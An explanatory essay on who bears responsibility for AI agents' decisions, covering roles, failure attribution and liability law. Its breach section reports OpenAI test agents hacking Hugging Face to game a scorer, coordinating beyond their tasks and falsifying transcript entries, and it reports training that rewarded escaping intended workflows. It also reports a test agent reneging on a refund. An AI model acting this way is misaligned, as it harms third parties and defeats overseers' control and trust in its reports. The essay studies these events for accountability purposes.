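# Who is responsible for the decisions of an AI agent

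## What is delegated to an AI agent, and what responsibility means

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps toward a goal someone has set. When an agent's decision does harm, several people and organisations are involved. One company trained the model, another may have built the agent, and a third deployed it. Somebody gave it the task, and somebody else may have approved the result. Some writers think the agent can bear part of the responsibility. Others, including Fenoglio (2026) in *Asymmetric Communication*, hold that only the human participants are accountable. The party that deserves moral blame is not always the one that is legally required to pay.

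### From using a tool to delegating a decision

A person who uses an ordinary tool makes the decisions herself. On a travel website, for example, she compares the flights, picks one and pays. With an AI agent, she might write only that she has to be in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday and can spend $400. The agent then compares flights, selects one, perhaps with a connection through Madrid, and buys the ticket. She set the goal and the limits and decided to let the agent buy a ticket, but no person chose the route or decided whether the ticket would be refundable.

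Delegation means giving an agent the authority to make a class of decisions without asking each time. A manager who delegates refunds decides once, before seeing any claims, what the agent may do, how much money it may move and when it must stop and ask. The agent then decides individual claims, mostly without her seeing them. Decisions can become even harder to follow if the agent passes work on. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society describes a person who gives a task to one agent, which spreads the work across thousands of specialised subagents. He says no human can then easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

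An agent is also different from the model inside it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "agent" for long-running systems that keep their state, remember past interactions and adapt. The model alone does none of this. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) explains that a language model is stateless, so its answer to each call depends on its weights (the numbers fixed by training), the text it is given and chance. It remembers an earlier conversation only if someone saves that conversation in a database or log and feeds it back in. So if an agent behaves differently in December than in January and the model is the same, the cause is probably a change in the agent's memory, its instructions or the cases it receives.

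### The parties and what each of them decides

The trainer is the organisation that trains the model and so shapes its general dispositions, such as how literally it takes an instruction or how hard it pursues a target. EU law calls this organisation the provider of the model. The trainer makes its decisions before the other parties, often long before anyone has thought of the use in which the harm occurs, and its decisions affect every use of the model.

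The integrator builds the agent by adding memory, tools and instructions to a model. If the agent keeps notes on past cases, the integrator chose that feature and which cases the agent would learn from. Most of this work is done before the agent is used with real customers. The integrator may be the same firm as the trainer or the operator.

The operator, which EU law calls the deployer, is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its task, permissions and supervision. The operator's decisions start at launch and continue while the agent runs, because it can still change the target, withdraw a permission or switch the agent off.

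The user gives the agent a particular task, like the traveller with her $400, and usually knows very little about how the agent works. The approver is the person asked to confirm or check what the agent proposes or has done. The approver makes the last human decision before any harm, or the first one after it, based on whatever the screen shows.

These are roles, and one firm can fill several. A small shop that buys a finished agent is only an operator, while a large technology company may train the model, build the agent and use it with its own customers. A party's role depends on the decisions it made, which can make the role hard to establish when a contract calls the party something else.

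### Four senses of "responsible"

Of the four senses, causal responsibility requires the least. Anything that contributes to an outcome is causally responsible for it, even a storm. Moral responsibility requires more, because it means being a fit target of blame or praise. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, recall that in 1996 one of them, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays an active part in the death but has no intentions. On the account she drew from Joel Feinberg, blame requires both causation and fault.

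Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Cooper and colleagues take their version from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, an oversight committee or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, answer questions, accept a judgement and possibly face sanctions. People who did nothing wrong can be held accountable because they hold a certain office, can give the explanation or have the money to pay. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty.

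Writers use "responsibility" and "accountability" differently. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) uses "responsibility" for contributing to an outcome and "accountability" for having to answer or suffer sanctions for it. He wants the same people to be both responsible and accountable, since sanctions do little good when they fall on people who could not reasonably have thought themselves responsible.

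The party that causes a harm, the one to blame for it, the one that must explain it and the one that is legally liable are often different. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which advised residents on starting and running a business, told owners that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. Harvard Magazine points out that nobody at City Hall wrote code instructing it to give that answer; the model generated it. MyCity only gave advice, so it was hardly an agent in the full sense, but it illustrates the differences clearly. Suppose a café owner had believed the answer and kept part of her waiters' tips. Her act and the model's output would both be causes of the waiters' loss. Much of the blame would arguably belong to whoever released the chatbot without checking its output on wage law, and rather little to her, since she had asked an official source. The city would have to explain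 itself to residents and the press. The waiters' legal claim, however, would most naturally run against the café owner, because the rule on tips binds the employer. In reality, the chatbot's advice drew public criticism but never led to a court case.

### Control and knowledge

According to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually recognise two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had an adequate degree of control or freedom in acting. The knowledge condition requires that her state of mind was such that she can properly answer for the act and its consequences. Aristotle already held, according to the summary in Oxford University Press' *The problem of many hands*, that we are responsible when we decide voluntarily and are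 aware of what we are doing. Some lists, such as the one in the same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), have three conditions because they split control into a causal connection to the outcome and the freedom to choose otherwise.

A traditional rule for machines follows from the control condition, as Andreas Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The operating manual specifies what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict and control it and is therefore responsible for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the operator has lost control through no fault of their own, and responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down their house with a candle that works properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

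The knowledge condition gives people only a limited excuse. Thompson argues that an executive can be at fault without having foreseen a subordinate's particular lapse, because some patterns of failure are common enough in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. What a person should expect also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on computing describes a programmer who released a self-copying program, a worm, as an experiment and saw it spread far faster than he had expected. Worms were then relatively new, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept that excuse now. People are still gaining experience with AI agents, so whether those who deploy them are at fault for a harm depends a good deal on how much was known about such failures when it occurred.

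### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be held responsible, although no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias argued that learning machines create such gaps because they break the rule of the operating manual. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm and with a 20-minute signal delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society accepts the loss as it does with other accidents. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, learns from the terrain it has crossed, and also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the decision depended on data the machine gathered after landing. Matthias gives the same defence to the manufacturer of a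 learning lift that adjusts its own program to the traffic in a building and then strands an executive for half an hour, at considerable cost. He concluded that in a growing class of cases nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. He did not think giving up such machines was realistic. Matthias's machines change their own parameters while they run. In an agent built on a language model with fixed weights, the nearest equivalent is the memory, which the integrator chose to add.

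The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little. Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* described it in 1980 for governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and, as Cooper and colleagues recount, found the problem at four levels, which can all operate together. In a software company, no one person is responsible for every development decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, often on top of code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. If there is a physical machine, the fault may lie in the hardware or at the point where hardware and code meet. Cooper and colleagues add that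 a developer who builds on a model trained elsewhere is using a component that many people made. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the software and poor follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. One of the machine's operators testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and tended to ignore them. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

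Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. In a responsibility gap, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, though philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist. Where there are many hands, several people may well meet the conditions in part, and the difficulty is finding out who they are and how far each is responsible. Better records can help with that. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through reused models as a technical challenge that people can meet. Thompson advises describing the outcome more narrowly. Even if no particular person caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", someone may well have skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well.

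### An invented case: the refund agent

A hypothetical shop lets an AI agent decide refund claims. Each month the agent decides 10,000 valid claims (ones the shop should pay), worth $60 on average. At launch it refuses 1% of them, or 100 claims a month. At the average value, that is $6,000 a month that customers should have got back.

Each party in this invented case has made a choice that someone could defend. The trainer's model tends to optimize whatever measure it is given, which is partly why businesses find it useful. The integrator gave the agent a memory that keeps lessons from quickly closed cases. The shop, as operator, rewards fast closure and compares each month only with the one before. A clerk confirms the larger refusals in batches. The customers are users in a sense, since each sets the agent to work on her own claim, but they have no say in how it works.

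A year later, the agent wrongly refuses more than 5% of valid claims, or more than 500 a month, worth more than $30,000. Nobody instructed it to refuse more, and the rate rose in monthly steps too small to stand out.

In the twelfth month, the agent at this invented shop refuses a customer's valid claim for a $60 kettle. The trainer can say that it has never heard of the shop. The integrator can say that the memory worked exactly as the shop had agreed it should. The shop can point to twelve monthly comparisons, none of them alarming, and the clerk can say that a $60 refusal was probably too small to reach her batch. One of these excuses may fail, or all of them may fail in part. They may also all hold, in which case the refusal falls into the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Nobody can tell yet, because nobody has established why the agent refused a claim it would probably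 have paid a year earlier.

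## Reconstructing how the decision came about

Someone investigating the kettle refusal at the invented shop has to work backwards to establish what the agent did, on whose authority, through which steps, and with which model, instructions and memory. She can then rerun the claim with one of these changed and see whether the agent still refuses. Both tasks depend on records that somebody had to keep before the customer complained.

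### The harmful act and the authority behind it

She first needs to specify which claim was involved, what the agent did, when it did it and which rule made it wrong. If nobody can point to a rule under which the shop owed the customer $60, she has no error to explain, even if the customer is disappointed.

The mistake may come well before the harmful act. Suppose the agent misread the date on the receipt at its third step and sent the refusal at its ninth. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the system to fail, which here is the third. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that annotators can reasonably disagree about which step that is, because they make different assumptions about the right way to do the task. Someone who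 thinks the agent should have checked the shop's order system before looking at any receipt would put the mistake at the first step.

Examining a single act can also miss a change in the agent's behavior. On its own, the kettle refusal looks like one of the occasional mistakes the agent was already making at launch. Only the monthly count of wrong refusals suggests that something has changed.

The investigator then tries to find out who gave the agent authority over refunds, what that authority covered, and which accounts and credentials came with it. If the kettle claim fell outside those limits, she has to ask how the agent came to decide it. Otherwise, she looks at the person who set the limits. She may get stuck if several agents log in with the same credential, because she can't tell from the log which of them acted. A similar problem arises when agents give each other work, since perhaps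 no person decided that the second agent should have the task.

### Versions, records and stated reasons

The investigator also needs the model version, the instructions and the memory as they stood when the agent refused, since each of them can change the answer. The trainer may since have replaced the model behind the same product name, or someone at the shop may have edited the instructions and saved over the old text. The memory is the most likely to have changed, because the agent adds to it as it closes cases. By the time the customer complains, it may hold hundreds of lessons added since the refusal.

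Next she reads the record of the agent's steps. An opinion piece in Observer recommends recording what the customer asked, what data the system pulled, what it sent and what actions it took. It also claims, without giving figures, that most companies cannot produce even a basic log of what each system did.

Hand-offs between systems are even harder to reconstruct. The Observer piece describes a hypothetical patient who receives the wrong medicine after one agent helped with the diagnosis, another wrote the prescription, a third dispensed the drug and a drone delivered it. Each company has a log showing that its own system was not at fault, but nobody has a record of what one system passed to the next. The invented shop could have the same problem with its parcel carrier. If the carrier's system sent a damage report that the refund agent never received, the agent's log would show a refusal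 that was reasonable given the facts it had.

The record may also contain the agent's stated reasons. If someone asks a model afterwards why it did something, it produces a plausible explanation, which, as the same piece warns, can misrepresent what drove the answer. Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence because it could have influenced the act, but it can still leave out what mattered. Suppose the refund agent wrote that it refused the kettle claim because the receipt was blurred. The investigator can look for claims with blurred receipts from the first month. If the agent paid them, the blur alone doesn't explain the refusal.

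### Replaying the run with one element changed

The last stage is an experiment. The investigator gives the agent the kettle claim again with everything as it was, except that she swaps the twelfth-month memory for the memory at launch. One rerun proves little, because chance affects each answer and the agent may refuse today and pay tomorrow. So she repeats both versions many times. Suppose, to stay with the invented case, that the agent refuses in 40 of 100 runs with the later memory and in 2 of 100 with the launch memory. At most 2 of those 40 refusals would have happened anyway. If the replays match the original conditions and the rates are accurate, the probability that the customer would have got her money under the launch memory is at least

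(40 − 2) / 40 = 95%.

This figure is easy to misuse. Suppose the agent also drops to 2 refusals in 100 when she keeps the later memory and removes the reward for fast closure. Then the memory and the reward caused the harm together, and the 95% applies to each. The two percentages add up to 190%, so nobody can use them to split the blame between the integrator that built the memory and the shop that set the reward.

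In a replay, the investigator also has to simulate the outside world. If the agent originally looked up an order or asked the customer a question, she can give it the recorded answer. But if the agent takes a step it did not take the first time, no answer was recorded, and she has to make one up.

### How often software finds the failing step

Reading long logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Their benchmark, Who&When, labels each log with the responsible agent and the decisive wrong step. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the benchmark holds 184 logs, 126 from systems that a program assembled and 58 from one hand-designed system. Human experts discussed the labels over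 several rounds until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the mistake. The model read the whole log at once, judged it one step at a time, or repeatedly split it and chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one log, so a model that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent.

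Results have improved a good deal since then. In August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reported a new record on the automatically assembled systems, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its method found the exact step in 55.2% of cases and the agent in 71.2%. On the hand-designed system, it found the step in only 29.3% of cases, level with the best earlier methods, and the agent in 63.8%, below the 72.4% that an earlier method had reached. When Opus 5 just judged the logs one step at a time, it found the step in 42.4% of cases on the automatically assembled systems and 25.9% on the hand-designed one, so better models probably account for much of the progress since 2025.

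A method that gets close to the right step can still save an investigator a lot of reading. In *DeFA* (2026), a plain step-by-step method found the exact step in 27.2% of the Who&When cases but came within three steps of it in 60.9%. Attribution seems to be much easier on logs from a single agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves these logs out of its test on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

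These scores seem encouraging for the refund agent, which works alone, but they come from simpler cases than hers. *CoEvo-RSI* keeps only runs that contain one error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many datasets assume one clear root cause and supply only part of the record. It also warns that the position of the labelled step distorts the scores. If mistakes tend to occur at a certain point in the logs, a program can score well by always guessing that point, so the paper counts only the gain over such a guess. When a language model reads the logs, its verdicts may also change between attempts, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark, averages its results over three runs.

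The main difficulty in the kettle case is the assumption that a single step was wrong. If the memory made the agent a little stricter each month, the log of this one claim may contain no step that an expert would mark as the mistake. Even a correct answer identifies only a piece of software. To trace the decision to the integrator or the shop, the investigator still needs to know who gave that software its task.

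### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company's own AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm. Staff then used language-model agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and rebuild the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried commercial models, but the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the material, so they switched to a model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face now knew a great deal about what the intruder, an autonomous agent system, had done, but not which model powered the agents or who was running them. It reported the matter to the police.

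The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had meant to isolate the test environment from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

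It took a week from the end of the breach to connect it to OpenAI's agents. The public learned of the connection on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. Both companies had kept records of the same credentials, which settled the matter. Neither company could have made the connection alone, or at least not so quickly.

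OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged odd activity, and responders traced it to a run of the same test, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

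#### What the investigations found about causes

OpenAI at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributed the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's technical report attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages between agents that drew other agents in. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

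The report also traces the behaviour to training. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that models had been rewarded for breaking out of the intended way of working. One agent had to give a social media post a particular update time and found that the interface had no way to set it. It took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and got its reward. Such behaviour became more common during one training run that fed into the main model behind the breach.

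After the breach, OpenAI ran an approximate replay under changed conditions. It measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during the same test, first with the sparse instructions it uses for research and then with the software and instructions it gives paying customers. In preliminary experiments, the customer setup reduced the rate to less than 1% of the original. This is strong evidence that the setup mattered as well as the model. However, OpenAI ran the experiment itself. It also changed the software and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

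For six days, OpenAI also let in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

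The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the intruder was after the test's reference solutions, and OpenAI's report likewise describes agents looking for answers online. METR read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had worked out that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a general way to get a passing score. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. A false assumption about the test therefore helped drive the attack, and nobody could have discovered this from Hugging Face's logs alone.

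METR's findings also make it harder to establish who delegated what. OpenAI had set each agent a test task and told it to use only one specified weakness. Agents then gave each other assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with one coordinating agent. No employee had given these orders. However, OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and one researcher thought this might explain why they complied. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

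#### What stayed uncertain

METR's evidence was incomplete. Its transcripts and messages covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and most transcripts lacked some material, partly because the agents' environments had been restarting. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. It also had to estimate the times of individual actions, and it never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

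There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. The model made errors that they took some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though METR reports that the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except what is mentioned in the text.

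The biggest gap is in explaining where the behaviour came from. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the breach, which was sensible containment but meant that METR could not rerun it. METR's agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI's account of how training led to the behaviour therefore still rests on its own review. According to The Decoder, METR has argued elsewhere that a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and that this could take weeks or months.

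It is also unclear how typical the breach was. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that the company had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had made only 27 public, though no court has tested this allegation.

### What to record before anything goes wrong

OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment and run the agents, so investigators knew whose records to ask for once they had identified the company. In the invented shop example, three firms each hold part of the evidence. The Observer piece points out that when a chain of systems fails, each company has a strong incentive to blame the next, and a record that traces a hand-off also shows who is at fault. The parties are more likely to agree on what to record if they discuss it before a loss occurs.

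Each agent needs its own identity, recorded with everything it does. OpenAI had given many of its research agents one shared credential for an internal service and withdrew it from new work only after the July outage. METR had to match messages against transcripts to work out which agent had written what. Separate credentials would not have prevented the breach, but they would have made some of this tracing easier, provided the agents could not borrow each other's credentials or alter the log.

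The delegation also belongs on record, with its scope, its expiry date and the name of the person who granted it. At the invented shop, the entry might show that the head of customer service authorized the refund agent for six months to pay or refuse claims up to the amount at which the clerk has to confirm, but not to change its own limits. From the scope, an investigator can tell whether the agent had the authority to refuse the kettle claim. With that expiry date, the head of customer service would have had to renew the arrangement halfway through the year, when the refusal rate was already rising. She might have renewed it without checking the rate, but the record would then show that she had the opportunity.

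The name matters because an investigator can't question "the shop". Observer recommends naming a person for each deployed system who has the authority to change it or shut it down. This may not be the person who first gave the agent its authority, especially after a year, so the record should give both names and the date of the handover.

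## What the trainer answers for

The company that trained the refund agent's model appears in the invented shop's records only as a version number, and it never saw the kettle claim. To hold it partly responsible for the refusal, someone would have to show that one of its training choices contributed to the refusal and that it should have expected this kind of problem.

### What training settles

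Trainers build a model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, so the trainer's choice of data largely determines what the model knows. Then people, or other models following written guidelines, compare answers, and the trainer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The trainer teaches refusals in much the same way, by rewarding the model when it declines certain requests. For agents, the trainer also sets tasks that a program can score, such as repairing faulty code, and reinforces whatever the model did in the runs that scored well.

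Nobody writes down most of the dispositions that training produces. If the score depends only on finishing the task, training may reinforce shortcuts that the scorer doesn't catch and persistence at impossible tasks. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found rewards of this kind in its old training runs. The company presumably hadn't meant to give them, but it, not its customers, controlled the tasks and the scoring.

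Much of what shapes an agent's decisions is still undecided when training ends. At the invented shop, the trainer chose neither the reward for fast closure nor the memory. The investigator can get some idea of the model's part by replaying the kettle claim with a rival company's model and changing nothing else. Suppose the original model refuses in 40 of 100 runs and the rival in 38. Then the shop's setup would probably have caused errors in most models. If the rival refuses in only 5, the trainer has more to explain. Even the first result wouldn't completely clear the trainer, since both companies may have made the same mistake.

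### "We could not foresee this output"

When a trainer is accused of causing harm, courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen the exact act. The trainer may therefore be responsible even if nobody could have predicted the particular output, which is usually true because no company can list in advance what its model will do for millions of people.

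The classic British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in with one of the lamps, which fell down the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable even though nobody could have expected the explosion, because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a lamp would get burned. Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted over a worker. He lost because the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from the splash his employer could have foreseen.

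A trainer's responsibility depends largely on how broadly one describes the harm they should have foreseen. Trainers would be responsible for everything if they only had to foresee that "an AI agent will do something wrong", and for nothing if they had to foresee that an agent would refuse a $60 kettle claim over a blurred receipt. A fairer description includes a mechanism the trainer could have tested for, such as an agent that starts rejecting valid claims because it is rewarded for closing cases quickly.

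Tests of the trainer's own models are often the best evidence of what it could have foreseen. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated businesses, reported on a test in which it told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model promised a simulated customer a refund and then decided not to pay. After a result like that, a trainer can hardly claim to be surprised when an agent under pressure to meet a numerical target shortchanges customers. The invented shop rewarded speed rather than profit, so the match isn't exact, but the harm is similar.

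A trainer's responsibility for hacking by its agents depends heavily on when it knew, or should have known, that they might do it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists what OpenAI has since admitted. Its agents got past access controls with exposed credentials, injected commands into databases and servers, probed internal systems and spammed other people's websites, and the company has notified "dozens of third parties". Any trainer that has read this list knows that capable agents may break into systems nobody asked them to touch. OpenAI itself may have known earlier. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to pause signups. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating.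 If the researchers are right, the attack counts against the company only from the time it knew, or should have known, what its agents had done.

Relying on published tests gives trainers a reason not to test. A trainer that tests thoroughly and reports the results gives evidence to anyone who later sues it, while one that never tests can honestly say it didn't know. Courts usually deal with this by asking what a reasonable company in the trainer's position would have found out. That removes much of the advantage of not testing, though a plaintiff then has to prove what a test would have shown.

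### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take that care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. She doesn't have to prove that the trainer meant any harm. Dickinson Wright expects plaintiffs who can't prove intent to argue that a company knew, or should have known, that something was risky and released it without reasonable safeguards.

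The kettle customer's claim against the trainer probably fails because the trainer owed her no duty of care. Manufacturers owe a duty of care to strangers whom their products might injure, but American and English courts are much more reluctant to compensate a stranger who has only lost money. She lost $60, suffered no injury and has no contract with the trainer. Someone whose house burned down because of an agent's decision would have a much stronger claim.

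If there is a duty, the next issue is how much care it requires. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

B < P × L

Suppose a test that would have exposed the refund problem costs the trainer $200,000. The invented shop's agent now withholds about $24,000 a month more from customers than it did at launch, so the test looks expensive for this shop alone. But the trainer sells the same model to many businesses. If 100 similar shops use it and one agent in ten goes wrong to the same extent, the expected loss is 100 × 0.1 × $24,000 = $240,000 a month, so a single month's loss exceeds the cost of the test. A trainer should therefore decide how cautious to be by considering all the uses of its model together, even if each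 customer's loss is trivial.

The trainer might answer that no other company runs such a test either. Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radio receivers. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Hand held the owners of these two responsible because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but weak evidence in an industry only a few years old.

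Causation is hard to prove because other parties made choices after the trainer did. The trainer will say that the integrator's memory and the shop's reward caused the refusals. A court would ask whether those choices were foreseeable, and rewarding an agent for speed is ordinary business practice. The plaintiff would also need evidence about training that only the trainer holds. Replays help if the trainer still has the old model and lets someone run it.

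Finally, a $60 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The customers of the invented shop could sue as a group, but first someone would have to tell them that the refusals were mistakes.

### Product liability

In a product liability case, the court looks more at what was wrong with the product than at how careful the company was. American plaintiffs can argue that the design was defective, that something went wrong in manufacturing, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot's maker go forward. The ruling is encouraging for plaintiffs, but it did not decide whether the company was liable.

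It is harder to say what a product's design was when the product keeps changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data. The refund agent's memory changed over the year, while the model's weights stayed the same. Any defect may therefore lie in the integrator's decision to combine this model with this kind of memory. The trainer might still be at fault for failing to warn integrators about that combination.

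The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would establish that AI systems are products. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A plaintiff alleging defective design would normally point to a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that she could also win by showing that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't define. This second option could matter for language models, because it may be very hard to prove that a different training run would have produced a safer model.

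#### The EU's revised directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states had until the same date to write the directive into national law. A claimant therefore sues under a national version, such as the German or French one, and may have to rely on the old law for a while if the country missed the deadline.

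Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controlled the product, for example because it supplies updates or failed to supply a necessary security update. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The integrator most naturally counts as the agent's manufacturer, and the trainer as the maker of a component, the model. Makers of defective components are liable too, but not if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. At the invented shop, the trainer would argue that the problem with the memory came from the design of the agent.

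The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, which can include requirements under the EU AI Act. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

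The directive allows a narrow defence of unforeseeability. The manufacturer must prove that, while it controlled the product, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A trainer can't use this defence if researchers elsewhere had already published the problem, even if the trainer never looked for it. Member states may restrict the defence in some circumstances.

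The directive is nevertheless of little use in either of the cases discussed so far. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The kettle customer has lost only money, and Hugging Face is a company. Someone whose agent deleted her family photographs would have a much better claim.

### The American proposals of October 2026

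The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue. But intent is hard to prove against a company that had no idea what its agent was doing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on September 30 (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He also thought civil courts could already hold AI companies accountable under state tort law and federal consumer protection law.

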